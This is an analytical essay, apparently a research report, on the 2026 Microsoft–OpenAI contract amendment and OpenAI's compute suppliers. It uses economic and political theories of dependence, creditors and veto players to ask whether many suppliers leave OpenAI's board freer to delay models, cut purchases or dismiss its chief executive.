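### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Less than six weeks after the Financial Times article, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the disputed terms. OpenAI (2026) listed the changes in an announcement, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

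| Subject | Terms from October 2025 | Terms from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | All products on any cloud |
| New products | No published rule that Azure comes first | Azure gets them first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
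| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same percentage until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Microsoft's shares | About 27 per cent at closing | No change |

OpenAI's biggest gain was in distribution. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Bedrock had added GPT-5.4 the day after the announcement, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amazon began previewing the stateful agent product the same day. The engineering must have been nearly finished already, so Microsoft's contract was probably the main obstacle.

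Azure's right to new products first is hard to value because the announcement does not specify how long other clouds must wait. If Amazon can offer a model a day later, the right is worth very little. A three-month delay would matter much more, since developers often release new models within that time. The exception is also oddly worded, because read literally it applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support a product. Microsoft might therefore be able to delay a launch everywhere if it wanted to offer a product but was not ready. The full contract presumably deals with this.

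The licence lets Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models for as long as before, but OpenAI can now grant similar rights to other companies. This weakens Microsoft's position as a seller of OpenAI's technology but doesn't affect Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot.

The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft is reportedly $38 billion, which happens to equal the value of the first AWS contract. If OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, it will reach the cap after earning $190 billion. OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and forecasts $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate between those years, and the cap counted payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would reach the cap towards the end of 2028. Without a cap, it would owe a total of about $152 billion by the end of 2030, so the cap would save it about $114 billion.

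If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $36 billion a year, however, it would owe only $36 billion by 2030 and would never reach the cap. Microsoft therefore gave up money it would receive only if OpenAI did very well, in which case Microsoft would also own a large share of OpenAI.

In exchange, a finding of AGI could no longer end the payments to Microsoft early. Microsoft also stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, presumably from sales of OpenAI's models. Microsoft could also benefit from OpenAI's new freedom to use other clouds. GeekWire reported in February that the revenue OpenAI shared with Microsoft included income from partnerships with other cloud companies. If that is still true, Microsoft would receive about 20% of what OpenAI earned through Amazon, until the payments reached the cap.

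OpenAI's announcement does not mention its order for $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's backlog did not fall noticeably over the following months, so the order almost certainly survived.

Microsoft gave up the right it had reportedly threatened to enforce, and in return it got safer income and lower costs. I read this as the sale of a right whose legal value was uncertain, rather than as a defeat. It is unclear how far the threatened lawsuit influenced these terms, but Microsoft might have got less if OpenAI's directors had thought it would never sue.

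### Microsoft's shares and revenue

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has become more valuable as its percentage has fallen. In the funding round that ended in March 2026, new investors bought about 14 per cent of OpenAI for $122 billion. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had an option to take part but had not yet done so. If Microsoft never took part, its 27 per cent stake would have fallen to about 23 per cent, worth roughly $197 billion. A dispute that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would then reduce the value of that stake by nearly $20 billion.

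Microsoft would also lose a very large customer. OpenAI provided $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, about 7 per cent of the $331 billion total. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, noted that this figure includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments as well as its purchases. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI provided $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of the total. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

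Corden (2026) relayed an estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that around 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI business still depended entirely on OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that nearly 90 per cent of its cloud revenue came from customers other than "frontier model companies", meaning developers like OpenAI. Both figures could be right, because most of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from ordinary software and storage. OpenAI could therefore account for most of the AI revenue but only about a tenth of all cloud revenue.

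Microsoft does not disclose how much profit it makes from OpenAI. Revenue-sharing payments cost it almost nothing to earn, while renting out chips requires expensive data centres. The $10 billion is therefore a poor estimate of the profit Microsoft would lose, but a reasonable estimate of the cash at risk in the first few months, when it would still be paying for the data centres. A sudden break with OpenAI could have taken up to half of Microsoft's free cash flow in the September quarter, which was $18.6 billion according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

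### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Microsoft's backlog shows how much it expects to earn from OpenAI later. The backlog rose from $368 billion in June 2025 to $392 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. By December, after OpenAI's $250 billion order, Microsoft put it at $625 billion, and it reached $678 billion in June 2026.

On the July 2026 investor call, Hood said the backlog had grown by 84 per cent in a year, or by 25 per cent without OpenAI. If none of the $368 billion backlog in June 2025 had come from OpenAI, other customers' orders would have grown to $460 billion. The remaining $218 billion, about a third of the total, would be OpenAI's.

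This is a minimum, because OpenAI had already committed to spending on Azure before June 2025. If those earlier orders came to $50 billion, for example, OpenAI's part of the June 2026 backlog would be about $280 billion, or 41 per cent. Oracle is more exposed, because OpenAI accounts for around half of its backlog.

OpenAI's part of Microsoft's backlog seems to have stopped growing. Hood attributed all the growth between March and June 2026 to customers other than frontier model companies. By September the total backlog had fallen slightly, to $677 billion. OpenAI is still increasing its use of Azure, but it is working through the order it placed in 2025 and seems to be placing most of its new orders with other suppliers.

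Microsoft could rent some of OpenAI's capacity to other customers if the two companies separated. It was still adding capacity quickly, spending $41 billion on equipment and buildings in the June quarter. Like CoreWeave and Oracle, though, it would struggle to find those customers in a slump.

### Leverage or mutual dependence

OpenAI still relies heavily on Azure, despite its contracts with other suppliers. If its revenue-sharing payments were $5 billion to $6 billion in the year to June 2026, it spent about $18 billion on Microsoft's services. That is more than two and a half times the most that Oracle can have earned from OpenAI over nearly the same period. At the September quarter's rate, OpenAI is paying Microsoft $40 billion a year, more than the revenue OpenAI expects for all of 2026.

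A complete break would therefore hurt OpenAI far more than Microsoft. OpenAI might not survive, because no other company could quickly replace so much capacity. But Microsoft would breach a contract, lose about a tenth of its revenue and damage an investment worth nearly $200 billion, so OpenAI's directors would have little reason to believe a threat to cut off that capacity unless OpenAI had stopped paying.

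Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI has changed since 2023, when it most needed OpenAI's researchers. In July 2026 Nadella told investors that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's new system, which can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself. He said one of Microsoft's models matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. Nadella had good reason to play down Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI, and common Excel tasks are not the hardest test. Still, Microsoft could replace OpenAI's technology more easily than before, but its revenue from OpenAI had grown too large to replace easily.

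Microsoft warned shareholders in its *Form 10-K* (2026) that partners who are also large Azure customers might move their work elsewhere, and that it had "limited ability to control or influence" the companies it partners with. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents, so the wording is weak evidence. Microsoft also warned that it might change how it allocates capacity while data centres are scarce, which is a more realistic danger for OpenAI than a shutdown.

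Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI's board has shrunk considerably. Microsoft has lost its exclusive rights over the API and almost certainly its veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, and it has little promised investment left to withhold. The two companies now depend on each other, which limits how Microsoft can use Azure to apply pressure, though OpenAI remains more vulnerable. Microsoft can still decline to expand beyond its existing commitments or deliver new capacity late. OpenAI could respond by placing its next order with Amazon, if Amazon had spare chips and OpenAI could afford them.

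## Why more suppliers could free a board or bind it

By late 2026 OpenAI was buying compute from at least half a dozen companies, and Microsoft had lost most of its special rights. Work by sociologists and economists gives good reasons to think this leaves OpenAI's directors freer, but other economists and political scientists have explained how each extra partner can make an organisation harder to change. The evidence comes from car makers, borrowers and parliaments, so it is more useful for working out which facts matter than for predicting what OpenAI's board can do.

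### Power as the other side's dependence

The argument that more suppliers could free a board goes back to a theory from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person or company. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and treated it as equal to B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B badly wants what A provides, and less when B can get it elsewhere without too much difficulty.

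Emerson gives the example of a lender with no competitors, on whom every home builder depends. On his theory, a second lender would weaken the first one's power even over builders who stayed with it, because they could now switch. OpenAI has similarly found alternatives to Azure, but its demand for compute has also grown enormously, which in Emerson's terms increases its dependence again.

Pfeffer and Salancik built on this idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarise the book's advice to managers as choosing the least constraining arrangement that reduces their dependence. Finding a second supplier constrains an organisation very little. Alliances and minority investments constrain it more, and putting a supplier's representative on the board means "trading sovereignty for support". A merger is the most constraining.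 By this ranking, an ordinary contract with Oracle constrains OpenAI's board less than Microsoft's observer seat did, while Amazon's combination of chips and shares constrains it more than the Oracle contract.

The logic is stronger than the evidence. Davis and Cobb point out that Pfeffer and Salancik compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for individual companies. For example, the data seemed to show competitors sharing directors, which American law has banned since 1914. The industry categories were probably too broad, since the chemicals category included drug companies, soap makers and paint makers.

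Pfeffer and Salancik also expected outside pressure to affect who runs an organisation. In Nienhüser's account of their reasoning in *Resource Dependence Theory*, outsiders create uncertainty, which changes who has power inside the organisation. That shift in power affects which executives it appoints and removes, and those executives change what it does. A company with many suppliers might therefore come to favour leaders who are good at raising money and negotiating contracts, even if no supplier asked for them. OpenAI's two new directors from banking could be an early example, though its possible stock market listing explains their appointment at least as well.

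### Hold-up and the second source

Economists make a similar case for alternatives when they study hold-up, in which one company exploits another's investment in their relationship. Ahern and Harford (2014), citing work by Klein, Crawford and Alchian, explain that the problem grows with uncertainty and with investments specific to the relationship. AI compute involves both, since nobody knows how much OpenAI will need in 2030, and much of the work its engineers do to adapt software to Amazon's Trainium chips is useless in Oracle's data centres.

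A buyer can protect itself with a second source, meaning a supplier it has already tested and could quickly buy more from. This costs money, because engineers do some work twice and the buyer may lose discounts for large orders. But the buyer benefits even if it never moves any work, because the main supplier knows it could.

The second supplier has to be a serious competitor, though. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) describe an example where two bidders compete for an object that the seller can split into two pieces. They list six stable outcomes, in which the seller earns between 3 and 7. Two of these outcomes divide the object the same way, yet the seller earns 7 in one and 3 in the other, because each bidder offered 7 for the whole object in the first case and 3 in the second. The seller accepts neither bidder's offer for the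 whole object, but those offers determine how much the bidders must pay for the pieces. Similarly, a cloud company that could take over only a little of Azure's work would do little to restrain Microsoft, even if OpenAI already rented some chips from it.

The suppliers must also be independent of each other. Loertscher and Marx show in *Merger Review for Markets with Buyer Power* that a merger of suppliers harms the buyer unless it cuts their costs, although a buyer with bargaining power is harmed less when the merging suppliers are alike. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* (2014), a study of advertising agencies, found that clients shared by merging agencies reacted to the mergers. The researchers had expected these clients to withdraw, depending partly on their alternatives.

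### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much difference extra suppliers could make. Suppose the board values a decision at 30, so abandoning it would cost 30. Losing all its compute would cost 10 a month, and losing part of it would cost a proportional amount. The loss from a withdrawal is then:

10 × the share of compute withdrawn × the months needed to replace it

The last column of the table applies the earlier rule that the board should give way when the expected loss is greater than what it would lose by giving way.

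| Who withdraws | Months to replace | Loss | When the board should give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole supplier | 12 | 120 | If withdrawal is more than 25 per cent likely |
| One of five equal suppliers | 4 | 8 | Never |
| Four of the five together | 4 | 32 | If withdrawal is more than 94 per cent likely |
| All five together | 12 | 120 | If withdrawal is more than 25 per cent likely |

The board can ignore any one of the five suppliers, even one that is certain to withdraw. A single supplier would have leverage only if replacing it took more than 15 months. But if all five withdraw together and replacing them still takes a year, the board is no better off than it was with one supplier.

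These results depend on each supplier providing the same amount of compute. A supplier that provided half the compute and took eight months to replace could impose a loss of 40. OpenAI's suppliers are far from equal, and it still spends much more with Microsoft than with Oracle. The loss also may not be proportional to the compute withdrawn. Losing a fifth of the chips would do more harm if they were serving paying customers than if OpenAI was using them for research that could wait.

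### One agent with several principals

Economists call someone who wants a job done a principal, and the person who does it an agent. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, studied an agent whose action affects several principals with conflicting wishes, such as a firm that both state and federal governments want to tax and influence. Their model works like this:

1. Each principal separately announces what it will pay the agent for each possible result.
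2. The agent adds up the offers and chooses an action, or refuses to take part.
3. The principals see the result, but not the action, and pay what they promised.

Small incentives add up because the agent responds to their total. In the calculation above, a supplier that threatens a loss of 8 has no leverage by itself. If all five make that threat, even without coordinating, and each still takes only four months to replace, the board faces a possible loss of 40, which is more than the decision is worth.

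But Bernheim and Whinston also found that separate principals may be weaker than a united group. Under certain conditions, the agent makes less effort than the principals would jointly want, because each principal gets only part of the benefit from a stronger incentive but bears the full extra cost. Suppliers would have a similar problem. Each would lose revenue by withdrawing compute, while all might benefit if the board gave way, so each might leave the threats to the others. In the calculation, the board should hold firm unless it thinks each of the five suppliers is more than 75 per cent likely to act, compared with 25 per cent for a sole supplier.

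A veto would remove this weakness, since one principal could then stop the agent without help. Bernheim and Whinston assume that any principal can keep the agent from taking part, but write that they could easily reformulate their results without this assumption.

Whether the agent can turn a principal away also matters. Martimort and Stole compared an agent that can choose among principals with one that must deal with all of them or none. Both agents can produce the same amount, but the division of the gains differs. A board that could drop Cerebras and keep Oracle would presumably get better terms than one that couldn't run its service without every supplier.

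### Creditors who all have to agree

A company that has committed to years of compute purchases has obligations much like a borrower's. If it cannot pay in full, it may ask its suppliers to accept less. In Lehar's analysis of debt renegotiation, bargaining with a single creditor always succeeds, but additional creditors make failure more likely. *The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) gives hold-up by individual creditors as an important reason for this.

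Suppose a company owes five suppliers 20 each. It can afford to pay 85 in total, but if talks fail it will go bankrupt and the suppliers will recover only 60 between them. The company offers each supplier 16. A single supplier owed the whole 100 would accept 80 rather than 60. But with five suppliers, if four accept, the company has 21 left, enough to pay the fifth in full. The fifth therefore does better by refusing, and all five can reason the same way. If two refuse, the company has only 37 left to cover debts of 40, and the deal collapses.

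Bolton and Scharfstein (1996) argued in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors* that the difficulty of renegotiating with many creditors discourages managers from defaulting on purpose, because they can't count on getting easier terms afterwards. But it also hurts a company that runs short of money for reasons its managers can't control, since the company then needs a deal and may not get one. The best number of creditors balances these two effects.

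OpenAI's board could face this problem even if the company had plenty of money. If the directors decided to train fewer models for safety reasons and asked suppliers to cut OpenAI's orders, the suppliers would see a customer that could pay but preferred not to. Signing with many suppliers may have made OpenAI's promises more believable and also harder to take back.

Some debtors can benefit from their creditors' lack of coordination. Hege and Mellabarral's *Collateral Renegotiation and the Value of Diffusely Held Debt* describes a company that repeatedly offers creditors more collateral in exchange for new terms. A creditor that refuses risks ranking behind those that accepted. OpenAI could try something similar by promising future orders to the suppliers that agreed first, though this would work poorly if those suppliers doubted that OpenAI would have future orders to place.

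### How vetoes add up

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. He argued that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when they want different things, and when each group is more united.

Suppose that each party with a veto has a 20 per cent chance of objecting to a decision, independently of the others. With one such party, the chance of a block is 20 per cent. With five, the chance that nobody objects is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance of a block rises to about 67 per cent. The amount of compute each party supplies doesn't affect this, because a company that provided 1 per cent of OpenAI's compute could still block a decision if its contract required its consent.

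Counting vetoes can exaggerate the difficulty, however. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, showed that a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no further constraint. Suppose the board wants to delay a model, and three suppliers with vetoes have ideal delays of one, two and three months. If each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal, they will accept delays of up to two, four and six months respectively. Together they will accept at most two months, and removing the middle supplier's veto would not change that limit. A fourth supplier with a veto that opposed any delay would block the decision.

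Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, tested the theory on laws about working hours and conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with many veto players passed significant laws less often than countries with few, particularly when the veto players disagreed strongly. Tsebelis also cites the European Union. Under rules that took effect in 1987, its governments began taking more decisions by qualified majority instead of unanimously, and they completed the single market within five years. This evidence is most relevant to written consent rights, because parliaments have formal voting rules and most suppliers influence a company less formally.

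A veto only lets a supplier block changes. If OpenAI's directors want to keep the nonprofit in control, a supplier cannot use a veto to make them give up that control. But OpenAI's existing contracts commit it to buying much more compute, so a veto over changes to those contracts would keep the company expanding even if its directors wanted to slow down.

Tsebelis used the same theory to argue that judges and officials become more independent when many veto players would have to agree to overrule them, though he had better evidence for judges. A board would be similarly protected if its suppliers could punish it only by acting together, as OpenAI Group's shareholders must to dismiss a director.

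### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

"Dependence" can refer to two different things. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) distinguished power imbalance, which is how unequally two companies depend on each other, from mutual dependence, which is how much they depend on each other in total. Wu and colleagues describe the usual measures as a ratio for the imbalance and a sum or average for mutual dependence. With invented losses from a break, the measures look like this:

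| Type of supplier | Buyer's loss | Supplier's loss | Power imbalance (ratio) | Mutual dependence (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with many other customers | 100 | 20 | 5 | 120 |
| Large, with few other customers | 100 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Small, with many other customers | 10 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

A large supplier with many other customers is the most dangerous to a board, because it can do great harm while losing little itself. If it had few other customers, the directors might reasonably suspect that its threats were a bluff. A small supplier has the same power advantage in theory, but the buyer has so little to lose that it hardly matters. Spreading orders among more suppliers can therefore make a board freer without making its relationship with any of them more equal.

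Casciaro and Piskorski tested their distinction on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. A merger is one way for a company to gain control over a partner that constrains it. Mutual dependence made mergers and acquisitions more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarise the explanation, the weaker company is better able to overcome the stronger one's resistance to a merger when both depend on the relationship.

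Piskorski and Casciaro later examined profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992. Where mutual dependence was high, the stronger side could end up worse off than in an equal relationship, because the two sides traded less often even though it took a larger share of the gains. Neither study measured threats against a board, so both are only indirect evidence about OpenAI. They suggest that a powerful supplier may have good reason not to press its advantage against a customer it also needs.

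### The assumptions that matter most

Vetoes probably matter more than the number of suppliers. A small supplier can do only a little damage unless it has a veto, which would let it stop a decision completely, as Microsoft could have stopped the recapitalisation. Veto holders can also demand something in return for their consent. Suppose five of them each demanded 8, and the decision was worth less than the total of 40. The board would drop it, even though it would gladly have met any one of the demands.

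Shared interests among the suppliers can hurt or help the board. Suppliers that object to the same decisions are more likely to withdraw together, which brings the possible loss back to 120. Emerson noted that weaker parties can gain power by forming a coalition, as workers do in a union. Cloud companies that agreed to cut off a customer would risk breaking competition law, but they might all react to the same bad news without any agreement. If the suppliers hold vetoes, however, shared interests make a block less likely, because five parties that always agree have the same 20 per cent chance of blocking a decision as one party.

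The calculation also holds only if some supplier has spare capacity. If chips are so scarce that replacing one of the five suppliers takes 12 months instead of four, the loss from one withdrawal would be 24, and from two it would be 48. Spare capacity is easiest to find in a slump, when OpenAI would also have the most trouble paying for it.

Finally, a supplier may be unable to survive without OpenAI's business. The board could then safely ignore its threats, even if carrying them out would cost OpenAI 120. But the supplier's weakness might still limit the board's choices, because if the board cut an order and the supplier went bankrupt, OpenAI could lose the compute it wanted to keep. Emerson warned that equal dependence does not cancel power, and that the relationship may come to control both sides.

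## Three board decisions tested against the contracts

Having many suppliers makes OpenAI's board freer only if four assumptions hold: no supplier has a veto, the suppliers do not all react together, some supplier has spare capacity, and every supplier could survive losing OpenAI's business. The table compares the main suppliers on points relevant to these assumptions. "Not public" means the companies have kept a term confidential, and "unclear" means their announcements do not settle it.

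| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Exit terms | Ease of replacement | Rights over OpenAI's decisions | Supplier's own exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A further $250 billion of Azure services; timetable not public | Not public | Very hard; probably still the largest supplier | General veto almost certainly gone; any remaining investor rights not public | At least a third of its backlog, plus shares worth nearly $200 billion |
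| Oracle | Reportedly more than $300 billion | Not public | About a year and a half for 5 gigawatts | None known; contract not public | About half its backlog |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Only for insolvency or an unfixed serious breach; some time limits not public | Months | None over corporate decisions, but its lenders can block some contract changes | At most 17 per cent of its backlog |
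| Amazon | $138 billion | Unclear | Hard for work on Trainium, which only Amazon offers | None known; investors' rights agreement not public | At most 24 per cent of its cloud backlog, plus a $50 billion investment |
| Chip makers | Nearly 27 gigawatts announced, not all of it firm | Unclear; OpenAI forfeits unearned AMD and Cerebras shares if it stops buying | Slow for new chips, but most installed chips keep working | None known | Very high for Cerebras, low for Nvidia |

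The figure for Amazon is based on a cloud backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026, which Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic's minimum order makes up another 19 per cent of that backlog. A slump that hit both developers would therefore hurt Amazon much more than a dispute with one of them.

These suppliers are also less separate than they appear in the table. The Information reported that Broadcom would finance the roughly $18 billion production of OpenAI's own chips only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40 per cent of them. On those terms, Microsoft could delay OpenAI's main alternative to Nvidia by declining to buy the chips.

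### Anthropic's published terms

Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so it had to describe its compute contracts to investors. Three of its suppliers also supply OpenAI. The terms below come from Sean's account of the 2 November filing, except those for SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which come from Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

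| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For an unfixed breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
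| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, so using less compute would save it money only on spending above those minimums. For example, if it had bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would have to pay roughly another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments.

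SpaceXAI's contracts are much easier to leave, but SpaceXAI can leave them too. Short commitments are also expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching donations and on $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its long contracts. If the short-term compute cost 30 per cent more, Anthropic paid about $1.2 billion extra that quarter for flexibility.

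Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, by its filing of 10 November (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

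Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors. Zinner reported that Amazon may own no more than 12 per cent of Anthropic and Google no more than 14.99 per cent, though each can waive its own limit.

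OpenAI's contracts may well differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI placed much larger orders with Microsoft and Amazon, which could have won it better terms, but it was also a riskier customer. Anthropic's terms are still the best available guide to what these suppliers ask for.

### Resilience and fixed bills

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has argued that using many compute providers makes the company more resilient, and OpenAI's history supports her. In 2017 it wanted a very large number of servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the deal would cost too much, so OpenAI went to Google instead, GeekWire reported. More recently, OpenAI kept growing when one company's data centre ran late.

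But this resilience does not help directors who decide they want less compute, because it only protects OpenAI from getting too little. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, described the problem at Anthropic. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic's compute bills stay the same. Anthropic told investors it had to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

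Because OpenAI has large fixed bills and its subscribers can leave quickly too, its directors may choose faster growth even if no supplier has threatened them. This pressure comes from promises OpenAI has already made, so it is not leverage in the strict sense, but it can change the same decisions.

Making OpenAI more resilient can add to its fixed bills. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data centre capacity, which was meant for unexpected demand but could also help if a supplier failed.

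### Dismissing the chief executive

No published term lets a supplier object if the board dismisses Altman again. Microsoft's old approval rights covered mergers and changes of structure, not the choice of chief executive. Amazon's investment letter had redacted conditions, which might have included a change of leadership, but Amazon has now paid in full. One of the private investor agreements could still include a right to be consulted.

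In 2023, however, Microsoft did not need a contractual right to offer OpenAI's staff jobs. Staff who wanted to leave today would have more employers to choose from. Anthropic was small in 2023, but it now has its own compute contracts and the money to hire a large group. Google, Meta and Amazon also develop AI models. Microsoft still has the advantage of a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

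Spare compute is harder to find. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that supply met only about 70 per cent of demand, according to a Chinese report from September 2026 (鲍 and 张, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*). Much of the existing compute is under contract to OpenAI, and suppliers could not give those machines to OpenAI's former staff while OpenAI was paying for them. If most of the staff left, OpenAI might stop paying after some months, and the suppliers could then rent the machines to the staff's new employers. Until then, many of the researchers would have less compute than they were used to.

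Short contracts could release some capacity sooner. From early 2027, SpaceXAI can give Anthropic 90 days' notice and take back capacity for which Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month. That capacity would be enough for a large new research team, though Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might deter some OpenAI staff from working for him.

Hiring everyone would also cost far more than it would have in 2023. Microsoft's estimate then was $25 billion, about 29 per cent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. The same share of an $852 billion valuation would be nearly $250 billion. That figure is probably too high, because new investors have diluted the employees' stakes and some employees have sold shares, but even a third of it would be a very large purchase for any company. It is more likely that several companies would each hire some of the most valuable researchers.

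Such a split would hurt OpenAI, but the researchers would also work more slowly with different models and too few chips. Directors worried about safety might accept this outcome more readily than the wholesale move to Microsoft they faced in 2023.

The assumption that no supplier has a veto seems to hold for this decision. Scarce compute helps the board because it limits what other companies can offer the staff. The assumption that suppliers would not react together is weaker. Suppliers, lenders and investors would all hear about a dismissal on the same day, and any of them might delay new money or capacity until it was clear who was in charge.

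The evidence suggests that the board is freer from suppliers than it was in 2023. It is less clear whether the board is freer from its own staff, who would no longer need a single company to hire them all if they quit.

### Delaying a model on safety grounds

The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release without asking any supplier, and no known contract lets a supplier veto that decision. The pressure to release would come from lost revenue.

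The size of the loss depends heavily on what customers do. If revenue grows at a steady rate between OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 and 2030, it will reach about $112 billion in 2028. Suppose the committee held back a major model for six months that year. If most customers kept using the older models and revenue fell by a tenth during the delay, OpenAI would lose about $6 billion. If the delay instead set back the whole forecast by six months, revenue in 2028 would be about $84 billion, a loss of $28 billion.

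OpenAI could probably cover the smaller loss with borrowing or new investment. The larger loss is nearly half of an average year's payments to Oracle. OpenAI already expects to spend an average of $56 billion a year more than it earns until 2030, and the larger loss would increase that shortfall by half.

The delay would do little to reduce OpenAI's bills if its contracts have minimum payments like Anthropic's. A long delay might then reach the suppliers' lenders in this way:

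1. OpenAI earns less than it planned, but owes its suppliers the same amount.
2. It uses up cash and tries to raise more, probably on worse terms.
3. If it cannot raise enough, it pays some suppliers late.
4. The suppliers have to pay their own interest and rent without OpenAI's money.

CoreWeave's lenders might notice the problem late, because one of their main tests counts bills CoreWeave has sent as well as cash it has received. Oracle has less room to wait and would probably ask sooner for security or faster payment.

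OpenAI could reduce the damage by using the chips reserved for the delayed model to serve existing users or run safety tests. According to 鲍 and 张, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute. A delay of a few weeks might therefore cost very little, but OpenAI has never disclosed what its earlier safety delays cost.

Funding conditions could make a delay more expensive. Zinner reported that Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of further financing, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. A safety delay that reduced Anthropic's sales could therefore cost it financing as well, even if Google didn't object to the delay or know the reason for it. No such condition is known to apply to OpenAI now that Amazon has paid. If OpenAI needs more money from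 its suppliers, its board should watch for one.

The four assumptions matter little if the delay is short, because OpenAI can keep paying and no supplier has a reason to act. In that case, the evidence favours the view that the board is free. In a long delay, the assumption that suppliers react separately would fail, because they all depend on the same revenue and the most indebted ones could not afford to wait. Having more suppliers would not help much, since OpenAI would owe money to all of them.

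The directors could still go ahead, since only the mission counts in their safety decisions. But they could reasonably conclude that bankruptcy would also harm the mission, so the fixed bills could influence even directors who ignored the share price.

### Cutting compute purchases

OpenAI has revised its total spending plans several times, which gives some evidence of how free it is to buy less. Malay Mail (2025) reported Altman's figure of about $1.4 trillion, and Fortune (2026) reported the lower figure OpenAI gave investors in February. The July figures come from Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

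| Date | Planned spending | Period and scope | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure, over eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute, to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | Compute, to 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, company presentation | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

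The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion overstates the cut because the two figures measure different things. 史 (2026) explained in *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* that the later figure covers fewer years and only compute. Five years at $175 billion a year would come to $875 billion, so the reduction was at most about 31 per cent. It was probably smaller, because OpenAI presumably meant to spend more in the later years. By July, OpenAI had reversed some or all of the reduction. Stan cautioned that the February and July figures may also cover different categories.

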